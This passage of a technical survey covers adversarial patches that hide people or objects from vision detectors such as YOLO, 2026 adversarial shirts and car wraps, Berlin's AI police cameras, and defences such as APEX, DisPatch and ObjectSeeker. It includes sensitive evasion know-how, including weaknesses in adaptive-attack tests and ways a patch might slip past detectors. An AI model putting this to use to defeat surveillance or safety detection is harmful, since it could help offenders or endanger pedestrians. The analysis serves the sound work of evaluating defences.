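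| mAP left (lower is better for the attacker) | AdvPatch | T-SEA | TriPatch, computed on the same model | TriPatch, computed on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1–1.2 |
| YOLO v5 | 13.4 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 5.0–10.9 |
| YOLO v9 | 15.8 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 14.8–25.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4 | 31.2 | 28.4 | 32.2–44.3 |

The last column depends on how the table of transfer results in Yan and colleagues is read. They label the rows as the targets but write in the text that the targets are in the columns. The figures above follow the text, because on the other reading a patch computed on YOLO v2 would work better against every other model than a patch computed on that model itself, which is hard to believe. Yan and colleagues also write that the attack works better on INRIA than on MS-COCO, a more varied collection of photographs, but for all eight models the patch computed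 on the model itself left a lower mAP on MS-COCO than on INRIA.

If the figures are right, a pedestrian patch transfers far better than the snack patches did. Part of the difference comes from the attack's goal, since hiding attacks also transferred best in the shop study. Another part may be that the patch covers some of the pedestrian. Yan and colleagues do not include a noise or plain patch in these comparisons, and a plain grey square was as effective as the naturalistic patch of Hu and colleagues against Faster R-CNN. Occlusion is less likely to explain the YOLO results.

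They call the attacker black-box, but that term fits only the last column, because the attack requires access to the internals of the model used to compute the patch.

In the physical test, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 cm square. The team ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (straight on and 30 degrees to either side). They report high success rates, with the best results from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres. With 20 trials per combination, one success changes the rate by five percentage points, so small differences between the settings mean little. They describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance. That might be realistic for a camera at a door, but most street cameras are much farther away. At 15 metres, the patch takes up a hundredth of the area in the picture that it does at 1.5 metres, unless the camera zooms in.

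### Shirts and car wraps

In 2026 several people tried such patterns outside the laboratory, and the press covered them widely. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert designed Digital Camouflage, a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes trying the shirt in front of a camera running YOLO. The model drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him, which disappeared when he held the shirt in front of his body and came back when he took it away.

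Weckert made the pattern by trial and error on his own copy of YOLO. He showed it a random pattern, checked its confidence that a person was present, rotated or recoloured parts of the pattern, and tried again. According to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*, he told the design magazine Dezeen that the strong colour changes excite the network's early layers while the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. That is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't test it. Any large cloth held in front of the chest breaks up the outline, and Koebler does not describe a comparison with an ordinary flowered shirt. Weckert expects the pattern to become less effective over time and plans a new one for each new version of YOLO.

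Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, runs a similar project called noRecognition. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), a reinforcement learning model proposes a pattern, a detection model tries to recognise the object under it, and the result guides the next proposal. Swearingen says he has run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source models he tried, including software that he links to Flock's licence plate readers, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI's face recognition.

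Those 11 successes came from more than one pattern. According to Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, the project itself admits that none of its patterns reliably fools all 11 models. This matters to buyers because a hoodie carries one pattern and its owner doesn't know which model the next camera uses.

Swearingen's car is the better test because it involved a commercial camera. In August 2026, at the Def Con hacker conference in Las Vegas, he presented a drive past a Flock camera in a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns, and told reporters that the pattern had been effective. Flock's cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the plate, make and colour for the police and other customers.

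In September, the video makers Donut Media, who had worked with him on the car, showed their tests in more detail. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says that the camera saves a picture only above 75%. With the whole body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap over the body and windows, so the pattern may not explain the whole effect. As in the shop study and the pedestrian study, covering more of the object helped. Few drivers could use the method. People would easily remember the car, and Czech law, for example, requires front side windows to let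 through 70% of the light, as Centrum.cz points out.

### The police cameras at Kottbusser Tor

Weckert made his shirt with Kottbusser Tor in mind, a busy square in Berlin where the police have put up cameras with automatic analysis. He says he cannot claim it works there, because he does not know which model the police use. He demonstrated only that the pattern hides a person from the version of YOLO he optimised it for.

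Most public information about the system comes from the police and the press. Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor* reports 30 cameras at 15 sites and names the supplier as Staige One, a company from Essen. The developers have trained the software to detect blows, kicks and people lying on the ground. When it detects one of these, a dark monitor in the police station lights up and a warning tone sounds, and an officer decides whether to send anyone. *Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum* (Meier, 2026) adds that the software lays a kind of stick figure over each person and compares its movements with the training data.

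Whether a shirt could disturb this depends on how the software finds the stick figure. Many such systems first run an object detector to find each person and then locate the joints inside the box. If the Berlin software works this way, a patch that removes the box also removes the figure. Other systems look for joints over the whole image and then assemble them into people, and a pattern on the chest would leave the elbows, knees and feet visible to them. Nobody outside the project seems to know which design the police have.

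The police say that the software does not register clothing, skin colour or sex, but this concerns only what the software reports. The network still processes the pixels of the shirt, and in YOLO these are enough to change the result for the whole person.

The cameras probably favour the police. According to *Jetzt beginnt die automatisierte Überwachung*, an article on the German news site Netzpolitik, they are two very high-resolution models from the Swedish manufacturer Axis, one of which takes a telephoto lens. Sharp images might help the wearer by reproducing the printed pattern better, but several cameras can film the same person from different sides, and the printed patches in the studies above worked best from the front. A fight also involves at least two people, and the software can still raise the alarm over the one without a patch.

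Even a shirt that always fooled the detector would hide its wearer only from the alarm. The cameras record everybody, and the police keep the footage for about a month. When an alert comes in, officers see an ordinary sharp picture. taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg* reports that the interior senator, Iris Spranger, said in the summer that officers would see only stick figures and had to correct this in October. Footage that becomes evidence can go to the Federal Criminal Police Office for face recognition, Meier writes.

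There is no good measure yet of how well the Berlin system works when nobody wears an adversarial shirt. In a comparable test in Hamburg, the software produced about 1,400 alerts in two months. Only 11 were relevant to the police, and it missed a brawl, according to taz. The Berlin project leader, Markus van Stegen, said he was convinced Berlin would not have 1,400 alerts.

The trial was still disputed in early December 2026. The police adjusted the cameras from late September and began testing on 7 October. *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, also on Netzpolitik, dates the start of operation to 28 October, while other reports date the start of a four-week round-the-clock trial to early November. No results from those four weeks seem to be public. Meier describes the installation as permanent. The Left, the Greens and the SPD are negotiating a new city government, and according to Meier their preliminary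 paper provides for a police evaluation in 2028. The Left and the Greens are challenging the police law behind the trial in Berlin's constitutional court. On 3 December the Chaos Computer Club, Amnesty International and other groups asked the negotiators in an open letter to end the project, according to *CCC, Amnesty und Co. fordern Kurswechsel in Berlins Sicherheitspolitik*.

### Two ways of seeing the wearer

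Papers on patches usually call the person with the patch the attacker, but Weckert and Swearingen see that person as defending themselves. Swearingen calls privacy "a fundamental right" and wants people to be able to opt out of tracking. He told reporters he had felt uneasy about going to a protest because cameras might follow the participants. Weckert worries about homeless people, since the Berlin software reacts to anyone lying on the ground. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten*, another Netzpolitik article, makes the same objection and points out that lying down is not an offence.

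The city's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, also criticises the cameras in an interview with Kurz (2026), titled *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet* ("The possibility of using public space anonymously is disappearing").

Spranger argues that the cameras protect people. She counts more than 900 offences around Kottbusser Tor in twelve months, over 300 of them physical attacks, and says the technology may save lives by bringing help sooner. If she is right, a shirt that defeats the cameras protects violent offenders as well as demonstrators. Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, an Israeli report on noRecognition, presents both sides and warns that criminals or hostile groups could use the patterns to slip past cameras at sensitive sites. A camera operator can't tell from the pattern whether the wearer has a good reason to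 use it.

Such clothing could also endanger its wearer in traffic. Yan and colleagues point out that driving systems use the same kind of pedestrian detection as surveillance cameras. A shirt that hides someone from YOLO on a street camera might also hide them from a car that relies on a similar model. Nobody appears to have tested the 2026 garments for this.

Critics of the garments object that they stop working and leave wearers with a false sense of safety. Reuter (2026), in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, recalls that face recognition had trouble with masks early in the Covid pandemic and then steadily improved. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train on them. Srugim adds that updating millions of installed cameras would be slow and expensive, so an old pattern could stay useful on an old camera. Weckert promises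 less than his coverage suggests. Reuter quotes his website, where he writes that the work is not a way to escape the police and does not promise anonymity. He presents it as a test and asks how far people should trust a surveillance system that a piece of cloth can switch off.

Besides retraining, a camera operator can look for the pattern itself. In a shop this is fairly uncontroversial, because a printed square on a bottle of wine has few innocent explanations. On a public square, a patch detector would flag anyone in a shirt with a bold enough pattern, and would draw more attention to people who wore the shirt to avoid being noticed.

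## Patch detectors that search the image

A shop or camera operator can look for the pattern itself by putting a patch detector in front of the object detector. Most such systems mark the suspicious pixels, replace them with something harmless and then run the object detector on the repaired picture. If this works on the bottle of wine, the cart recognises a bottle with a slightly odd label and bills the customer for wine.

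Other patch detectors only raise an alert. Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, object that this leaves the object detector's output wrong. A system that repairs the image can usually both correct the output and raise an alert. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, point out that the mask over the suspicious pixels can also serve as an alert. It shows a guard where to look, though not what is wrong there. Removing the patch can also restore detections of objects that the patch does not touch, because each output of a deep network depends on a large part of the image.

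Each step can go wrong. If the system misses a patch, the attack still works, and if it masks clean pixels, it may erase a real object. Filling in the masked area is riskier in a shop than on a street. A person is still recognisable after the system fills in part of their shirt, but two wines may differ only in the part of the label that it filled in.

The systems differ mainly in what they treat as suspicious.

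### Learning from example patches

Segment and Complete trains a network to recognise patches. Liu, Levine and colleagues attacked a Faster R-CNN to make 55,000 images, each with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels. They then trained a U-Net, a network that gives every pixel a score, to mark the patches in these images. During training they replaced 30% of the images with their clean versions, so that the network also learned not to mark anything in clean images.

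On its own, this network gave little protection against an attacker who knew the whole system. On MS-COCO photographs, the mAP was 49.0 without a patch and 14.4 with one, and the network raised it only to 18.7. A second round of training raised it to 40.5. In this round, the patches targeted the segmentation network itself, which had to learn to mark patches that it would otherwise miss. The training needed neither labelled objects nor the object detector, because the program knew where it had pasted each patch.

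Shape completion, which repairs holes in the mask, added the last few points and brought the mAP to 44.0. Suppose the patch is a square of 100 by 100 pixels and the network marks only 9,200 of its 10,000 pixels. The algorithm compares the network's mask with a square of that size at every possible position. It masks every square that differs from the network's mask on at most a set share of the square's area, say 10%. The true square differs on only 800 pixels, or 8%, so the final mask covers the whole patch. This is guaranteed whenever the network's error stays within the limit.

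The network's error is unknown in advance, so the algorithm starts with a limit of 10% and raises it to 37%, 56% and so on, up to 99.4%, until some square qualifies. At 99.4%, four stray pixels in a clean picture are enough to make the algorithm black out an area of about 48 by 48 pixels. This seems to be rare, since the mAP on clean photographs stayed at 49.0.

The network learns only from the patches it is trained on. Liu, Levine and colleagues tested it on patches shaped like circles, triangles and other shapes, and on two attack methods missing from its training, and it still performed well. But those attacks also let the optimiser choose any pixels, so their patches probably look much like the training patches. Naturalistic patches look different. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Segment and Complete located 38% of the garish patches of Thys and colleagues, but only 10% of the naturalistic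 patches of Hu and colleagues and 6% of those made with a diffusion model.

Detecting printed patches also required new training data. Liu, Levine and colleagues trained a larger network on 742 photographs from APRICOT, a collection of real scenes with printed patches. The patches were meant to make an object detector report a particular object. Their success rate on 138 test photographs fell from 8.0% to 2.2%, or from 11 successes to 3.

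*Adversarial Pixel Masking* (Chiang, Chan and Wu, 2021) trains a masking network without labels for which pixels belong to the patch. The network sits in front of a YOLO v3 with frozen weights and is trained only to keep the object detector's loss low, while a simulated attacker with access to both networks keeps computing new patches. The masking network learns to cover patches because that is the easiest way to lower the loss, and to let clean pixels through because covering them would raise it. On MS-COCO, the paper's strongest attack reduced the mAP from 52.3 to 26.1 without the masking network and to 46.8 with it. The mAP on clean images with the masking network was 52.0. The training patches were again unconstrained squares, so this method may have the same gap for patches that look like dogs.

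Ad-YOLO, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2021, detects patches without a separate network. According to Liu, Levine and colleagues, it adds a "patch" class to YOLO v2, so that the model draws boxes around patches as well as people. The 80-class model would then output 86 numbers per box instead of 85. This adds almost no computation at run time, and a box labelled "patch" is itself an alert. However, the owner has to retrain the object detector, whereas Segment and Complete works with any model. An attacker who has the weights can presumably design a patch that also lowers the "patch" score.

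NAPGuard (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, is designed to detect naturalistic patches. These are harder to learn to detect, because a dog printed on a shirt may be an attack or just a picture of a dog, and the network has to find a difference that people don't see. NAPGuard also needs patches to train on, as Wang and colleagues point out. Zheng and colleagues found that it detected patches more accurately than the other defences they compared.

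### Telling a patch by its statistics

A system that looks for unusual pixels needs no example patches. Local Gradients Smoothing, by Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2019), looks for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, which are common in many patches. As Chiang and colleagues describe it, the method divides the image into squares, adds up the changes in brightness inside each one and smooths only the squares where the sum exceeds a fixed threshold.

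Lettering on a wine label also has many sharp edges. In tests by Liu, Levine and colleagues, the method lowered the mAP on clean MS-COCO photographs from 49.0 to 42.7. Chiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can also make the patch smooth. The total variation penalty in many attacks already smooths it somewhat.

Jedi (2023), by Tarchoun and colleagues, looks for small windows of the image with high entropy, a measure of how varied their pixels are. A window's entropy is the sum of −p · log₂ p over all brightness levels, where p is the share of its pixels at each level. With 16 levels, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all the pixels have the same level, to 4 bits, when they are spread evenly over all 16.

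A window of 9 by 9 pixels on the wine label might contain 60 pixels of cream paper and 21 of black ink. These shares, 0.74 and 0.26, give an entropy of about 0.83 bits. A window on a garish patch might have its pixels spread about evenly over eight levels, which gives 3 bits. A threshold of 2 bits would flag the patch but not the lettering. It would also flag a label with a detailed photograph of a vineyard, and it would miss a patch made of a few flat colours. Jedi repaints the areas with the highest entropy before the object detector runs.

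PAD, by Jing, Wang and colleagues, finds patches using two properties that do not depend on a patch's shape or size. A patch's content has little to do with its surroundings (semantic independence), and its image quality differs from that of the rest of the picture (spatial heterogeneity). PAD makes a heat map for each property, then uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that cuts any picture into segments, to find the patch's exact outline.

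PAD paints the patch black, but detectors can still report the black rectangle as an object, as Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector SSD did in examples that Ma and colleagues show. PAD is also slow, taking about 30 seconds per image in the benchmark of Zheng and colleagues. *AntiStyler* (2026), another system in this family, is designed for speed. It masks pixels whose style looks "random" and cleans up the mask with simple filters.

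### APEX

APEX, a 2026 system by Wang and colleagues, combines several such statistics and is careful about where it computes them, because a small patch hardly affects a statistic computed over the whole picture. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels covers 0.5% of a 640 by 480 photograph, but 8% of a 100 by 200 crop around the wearer.

To find these crops, APEX runs the target model with a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5 or more. Wang and colleagues argue that a hiding patch lowers the confidence of a person's boxes below the usual threshold but not close to zero. They chose 0.1 after testing YOLO v3 at several low thresholds. At 0.1, it found 97% of the people in INRIA and 81% of those in MS-COCO. APEX merges overlapping boxes, discards those smaller than 16 by 16 pixels and examines each crop separately.

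APEX then makes two heat maps of the crop. The blur map starts from a blurred copy, in which fine natural texture fades but a patch's areas of colour remain. For each small block of this copy, APEX computes the mutual information with its neighbours, which measures how well the pixels of one block predict those of another. For example, if two blocks are each half dark and half light, their mutual information is 1 bit when dark pixels in one always match dark pixels in the other, and 0 bits when dark and light pair up at random.

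Neighbouring blocks in a natural picture usually predict each other fairly well, and a pasted pattern breaks this relation. Blocks of plain wall also share close to zero information, because they contain nothing to predict, so APEX gives more weight to areas with high local entropy. The published formula gives more heat to blocks that share more information, when by this reasoning it should give them less. Presumably the code inverts the map first.

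The boundary map is for patches that match their background in colour but have a sharp outline. APEX computes edge strength and direction in the image at full, half and quarter size, and highlights places where either changes abruptly.

APEX averages the two maps and keeps the hottest 15% of pixels. SAM cuts the crop into segments without identifying patches, and APEX treats a segment as a patch if the hot pixels cover more than 70% of its area. APEX keeps 15% of the pixels even when nobody is wearing a patch, so only the 70% rule prevents a false alarm. A compact, busy wine label might well exceed 70% and be flagged as a patch.

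Finally, APEX enlarges the mask slightly and uses LaMa, a network that extends the surrounding structure into that area, to fill it. Wang and colleagues preferred LaMa to a diffusion model because it is faster and less likely to invent content.

They tested APEX on eight attacks and five object detectors. For YOLO v3, some of the results were:

| Attack | mAP without defence | mAP with APEX | Patches located by APEX |
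|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 24.3 | 82.3 | 79% |
| Thys and colleagues | 38.5 | 90.2 | 82% |
| Hu and colleagues (naturalistic) | 22.5 | 78.6 | 71% |
| Diffusion model (naturalistic) | 23.3 | 81.3 | 68% |
| Flower-shaped patches | 15.7 | 76.8 | 62% |
| Infrared clothing with a QR-like pattern | 18.4 | 61.5 | 66% |

APEX restores most of the mAP even for naturalistic patches, which defeat Segment and Complete. But all eight attacks hide people. Wang and colleagues include altering attacks in their definition of the problem but report no test of one, so it is unclear how APEX would handle a patch that gets wine sold as milk. The low threshold matters less in that case, because the detector still draws a box around the bottle.

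With both maps on, APEX located 82% of the garish patches, with a false positive rate of 6%. Without the blur map, it located 62%. Without the boundary map, it located 94%, but its false positive rate rose to 24%, so the boundary map mainly keeps APEX from marking too much. With both maps on, the false positive rate was 11% for naturalistic patches and 19% for infrared ones.

Wang and colleagues count a false positive when a picture contains patches and APEX marks too large an area outside them. These rates therefore do not measure how often the system would flag an honest customer.

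For the physical test, they printed Thys and colleagues' patch 28 cm wide and filmed two volunteers wearing it indoors. Without a defence, the patch hid the wearer in only 20% to 30% of cases, depending on the object detector and the distance. With APEX it succeeded in 1% to 4% of cases, and Jedi did almost as well. The success rate stayed below 4% in the other lighting conditions, up to bright daylight. It rose to 6% over a striped shirt and 7% over a checked one, perhaps because the patch stands out less against a pattern.

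APEX had more difficulty with paintings. Wang and colleagues pasted patches into 1,529 pictures of people in styles such as Impressionism and Cubo-Futurism. APEX lowered the attack success rate from 72% to 18%, with a false positive rate of 28%. In the Mechanistic Cubist pictures, which resemble patches, it tended to mark the faces as patches.

APEX takes 7 to 9 seconds per image on one professional graphics card, or 1.2 seconds on eight. This may be fast enough for a cart that checks each new item once, but it is too slow for a live camera.

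Wang and colleagues also tested APEX against three adaptive attacks, which add terms to the loss used for the patch of Thys and colleagues. The first adds a term that counts the boxes above a confidence threshold, so that the patch would leave APEX nothing to crop. The second adds a term meant to hide the patch from the blur map, and the third adds both. In their plots, APEX restores the mAP to slightly below the level it reaches against ordinary patches.

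This is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The first term counts boxes, and a count does not change when a pixel changes slightly, so as written it gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues call the second a mutual information loss, but its formula only matches the average and spread of the patch's colours to those of its surroundings. A patch can match both and still share no information with its surroundings. They also mention an attack on the boundary map, but none of the added terms targets it. None targets SAM either, although the rule that accepts or rejects a segment depends on SAM. A patch that SAM merges with the shirt around it might escape detection, and Wang and colleagues list a patch shaped like part of a person among their failure cases.

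### Comparing the picture with what a clean one would look like

Another approach is to train a model to rebuild images, using only clean ones. The model will rebuild a shirt or a bottle fairly accurately. It has never learned to rebuild an adversarial pattern, so it either gets the pattern wrong, which reveals the patch, or replaces it with something more ordinary, which may stop the attack.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced NutNet in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds it. NutNet divides the image into blocks and rejects those that do not fit what the autoencoder has learned. Lin, Zhao and colleagues report that it adds only 8% to the object detector's running time because the autoencoder is small. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet protected objects better than any other defence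 in their benchmark, though it was only average at locating patches.

Naturalistic patches are also a problem for this method, because they look like the images the autoencoder was trained on. In the tests of Ma and colleagues, NutNet raised the mAP of YOLO v3 from 50 to 81 against the patches of Thys and colleagues, but only from 71 to 75 against the naturalistic patches of Hu and colleagues.

A diffusion model captures more about what clean pictures look like. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found that adding noise to the whole image and having the model remove it fails against patches, because the patch survives a little noise and a lot of noise changes the rest of the picture too. But when the model denoises the same image several times from a medium noise level, the copies agree on the background and differ at the patch, which helps to locate it. The researchers suggest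 that the patch is either more complex than anything in real photographs or out of place, so the model can't firmly predict what belongs there. A 2024 paper on the same system, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, calls this effect "Adversarial Anomaly Perception".

DIFFender adds noise to the image and makes two single-step reconstructions, one guided by a text prompt such as "adversarial" and one without a prompt. It repeats this three times, averages the differences between the two reconstructions, and keeps the areas where the average is large. It runs the full, slower diffusion process only if it finds such an area, which it then repaints using a prompt such as "clean".

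Kang and colleagues also replace the prompts with vectors that they tune on eight attacked images, so the system does use a few example patches. They tested it on image classification and face recognition, which don't depend on bounding boxes.

To protect object detectors, DisPatch repaints the whole picture, whether or not it contains a patch. Ma and colleagues lay a checkerboard of 32 by 32 cells over the image, and a diffusion model repaints the white cells, using the black cells as context. A second pass repaints the black cells, and the system combines the two results into a completely repainted picture. It then measures how much each pixel's colour has changed, smooths these values and sorts the pixels into two groups, small changes and large ones. The final image takes the pixels with large changes from the repainted picture and the rest from the original.

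The size of the cells matters. With a 16 by 16 grid, a cell could cover a small object entirely, and the repainted picture lost details such as a person's head and feet. With a 64 by 64 grid, the model had too little context, and the mAP of YOLO v3 under the patches of Thys and colleagues fell from 90 to 75. Fifty diffusion steps gave the same mAP as five, but took 3.2 seconds per image instead of 0.3.

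Half of the patch always remains as context while the model repaints the other half. This may be why a patch-like pattern sometimes stays visible in the result, although according to Ma and colleagues it no longer affects the object detector. They also tried patches that the diffusion model would leave almost unchanged, but this aim conflicted with fooling the detector. Without any defence, YOLO v3 scored 50 against the ordinary patch and at least 76 against these.

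DisPatch never concludes that an image has no patch. Its sorting step always produces two groups, so it replaces some pixels even in a clean picture. These replacements did no harm in the tests, where the average mAP on clean photographs of people rose slightly, from 94 to 95. But a shop that wanted an alert to stop thieves would need an extra rule to decide how large a change is suspicious.

The diffusion model and the object detectors in these tests were also trained on the same dataset, MS-COCO. A shop would have to train a diffusion model on its own products, or the model might generate a wine label that doesn't exist.

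### Looking patches up

Segment and Complete must be retrained when a new kind of patch appears. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) instead stores known patches in a database and uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to compare the input image with them. The method is called visual retrieval-augmented generation (VRAG). To protect against a new patch, the operator only has to add it to the database.

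Kazoom and colleagues filled the database with patches from three sources: Segment and Complete, the naturalistic black-box attack of Lapid and colleagues, and the original method of Brown and colleagues. They pasted each patch at random places in ordinary photographs, divided each photograph into a grid and stored the cells that overlapped the patch. An image encoder turns each cell into a list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists.

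VRAG divides a new image in the same way and looks for stored entries that resemble any of its cells. If the similarity passes a threshold of 0.77, VRAG puts the closest patches and some images containing them into a prompt for the vision-language model, which answers yes or no to whether the new image contains an adversarial patch.

Both models were much more accurate when given examples. On APRICOT, Google's Gemini-2.0 was 56–63% accurate without examples, depending on the size of the patch, and 94–98% accurate with four. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, an openly available model, improved from 49–55% to 92–96%. Kazoom and colleagues summarise the best accuracies as 98% for Gemini-2.0 and 95% for UI-TARS-72B-DPO. Both models are old, and newer ones might need fewer examples.

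All 873 test photographs in APRICOT contain a patch, so accuracy on it is the true positive rate, and a system that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The other test set, ImageNet-Patch, is more informative because half of its 400 images are clean. Gemini-2.0 scored 53% to 63% on it without examples, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 91% to 99% with four examples.

Neither test involves an object detector. The four models that Kazoom and colleagues set out to protect are image classifiers. The APRICOT patches were made to attack object detectors, but VRAG only has to detect the patches, whether or not they would have fooled a model. The comparison with other defences is also uneven. An undefended classifier with 97.5% accuracy on clean images scores 7.5% in the same table, which would be impossible if half the images were clean, so that figure must cover attacked images only.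 It is also the share of images labelled correctly, while VRAG's figures appear to be the share of yes-or-no answers that are correct.

VRAG doesn't need the target model's output, so a shop could run it in front of any object detector. With only 200 clean images, it is hard to estimate how many honest customers it would flag. At 98% accuracy on ImageNet-Patch, it makes eight mistakes. If four of them were on clean images, the false positive rate would be 2%, or about 200 false alerts for every 10,000 honest customers.

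## Patch detectors that compare or mask predictions

A patch detector can also look for a patch's effect on the object detector rather than for its visual pattern. If the object detector finds nothing in a cart where another model finds a bottle, one of them is wrong, and the system raises an alert. Hofman and colleagues call this inconsistency comparison. It needs no example patches, so a patch that looks like a dog should be no harder to catch than a garish one.

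The approach assumes that one patch cannot fool both models, which is doubtful for two ordinary models. Yan and colleagues' patches, for example, transferred well between YOLO versions. An attacker who knows which models are compared doesn't need transfer, because they can put both models' scores into one loss, much as Hu and colleagues computed a patch on three YOLO versions together.

Two systems from Princeton University rely less on this assumption, because they limit how much of the picture a patch can influence.

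### DetectorGuard

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) pairs an ordinary object detector with an image classifier that a small patch can disturb only locally. Hofman and colleagues mistakenly describe the classifier as an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. The mistake matters because DetectorGuard's guarantee depends on the classifier's special design.

The classifier is a BagNet, whose features (intermediate outputs) each depend on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels. In an ordinary ResNet-50 network the square is 483 pixels wide, more than a whole 416-pixel picture, so a patch in one corner can affect nearly every feature. The BagNet's squares are 8 pixels apart and give a grid of 48 by 48 features. A patch p pixels wide affects at most (p + 33 − 1) / 8 features in each direction, rounded up. A 32-pixel patch can therefore change at most 8 by 8 features,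 which is 64 of the 2,304, or about 3%.

DetectorGuard uses these features to map where objects are. A window of 8 by 8 features slides over the grid, and the classifier scores every object class in each window. Negative evidence counts as zero, so a patch can erase evidence for a bottle but cannot outweigh what remains. For each location, DetectorGuard adds up each class's scores from all the windows that contain it (at most 64) and keeps the highest class total. In the tests on PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, a location in the middle of the grid counts as occupied if the average score of its windows is above 32.

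The program then clears the occupied locations inside each of the object detector's boxes. If a dense cluster of occupied locations remains, it raises an alert. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the windows on a wine bottle average 50 and a patch has removed the bottle's box. If the patch also destroys 30% of the evidence, the average is 35, the locations stay occupied and the program raises an alert. If it destroys 40%, the average is 30, the map is empty and the program misses the attack.

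The comparison works in only one direction. When the object detector reports a bottle and the map is empty there, DetectorGuard outputs the bottle without an alert. This is deliberate, because classifiers built to resist patches are inaccurate. According to Xiang and Mittal, the best one at the time lost more than 20% of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. Because the comparison is one-way, an object that the classifier misses does no harm in a clean picture. With YOLO v4 as the object detector, AP on clean VOC pictures fell only from 92.9 to 92.4.

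False alerts occurred on 4.0% of clean VOC pictures and 1.6% of MS-COCO pictures. These rates are per picture, and a cart takes many pictures of each customer's shopping.

### ObjectSeeker

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) needs no second model. It runs the same object detector many times on copies of the picture, each with a different part blacked out. By default, it draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines and runs the detector twice for each line, hiding one side and then the other, which makes 120 masked pictures. The method works without information about the patch's size, shape or position because, unless the patch is enormous, some lines will miss it, and hiding the patch's side of such a line removes it completely.

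In a picture 416 pixels square, the lines are 14 pixels apart, since the program divides 416 by 31 and rounds up. (The thirtieth falls just outside the picture, at 420.) Suppose a wine bottle extends from 150 to 250 pixels across and from 100 to 340 pixels down. A thief has stuck a 40-pixel square on it, from 180 to 220 across and from 200 to 240 down. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture and about 7% of the bottle. These are the closest lines that miss it:

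| Line | Hidden side | Visible part of the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, at 196 | below | top 96 pixels (40%) |
| Horizontal, at 252 | above | bottom 88 pixels (37%) |
| Vertical, at 168 | right | left 18 pixels (18%) |
| Vertical, at 224 | left | right 26 pixels (26%) |

The object detector probably cannot identify the wine from the narrow side strips. But if it recognises the wine from the top 96 pixels, it outputs a "wine" box there, and the attacker cannot prevent this because the patch is not in that picture.

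The 120 masked pictures can yield many boxes for each object. ObjectSeeker therefore deletes a box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box with the same label from the unmasked picture. On a clean picture, the detector draws a box around the whole bottle, so the box around the top is deleted and the customer pays for one wine. Under a hiding attack, the unmasked picture yields no box for the bottle, so the partial boxes remain. ObjectSeeker groups those that largely contain one another and merges each group into one box. The boxes around the top and the bottom of the bottle do not overlap, so the output contains two bottles of wine unless boxes from other masked pictures link them.

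An attacker could try to use the deletion step to remove the good "wine" box by creating a false one, but the false box must cover more than 60% of the good box. If the good box is 100 by 96 pixels, that is more than 5,760 pixels, or 24% of the bottle. So the output always has a "wine" box that covers more than 24% of the bottle.

### What "certified" guarantees

The example proves that the thief fails with a patch in one position. An object is certified if the same argument works for every position the attacker may choose. The masked pictures that hide the patch are the same whatever is printed on it, so the check covers every possible pattern without running an attack, including a pattern designed by an attacker who knows the whole defence. Xiang and Mittal check DetectorGuard in a similar way. For each patch position, they set all the class evidence the patch could reach to zero and test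 whether a cluster of occupied locations remains on the object.

The guarantee applies only to hiding attacks with a single patch of a stated size. ObjectSeeker's main tests use a square patch covering 1% of the picture. ObjectSeeker guarantees that a certified object gets a box with the right label that covers at least part of it. DetectorGuard guarantees either a box on part of the object, with any label, or an alert.

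Xiang and colleagues tested both systems with the same object detector, YOLOR, and the same 1% patch. They set the confidence threshold so that YOLOR found 80% of the objects in clean VOC pictures and 60% in MS-COCO.

| Share of all objects certified | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard, VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
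| DetectorGuard, MS-COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| ObjectSeeker, MS-COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

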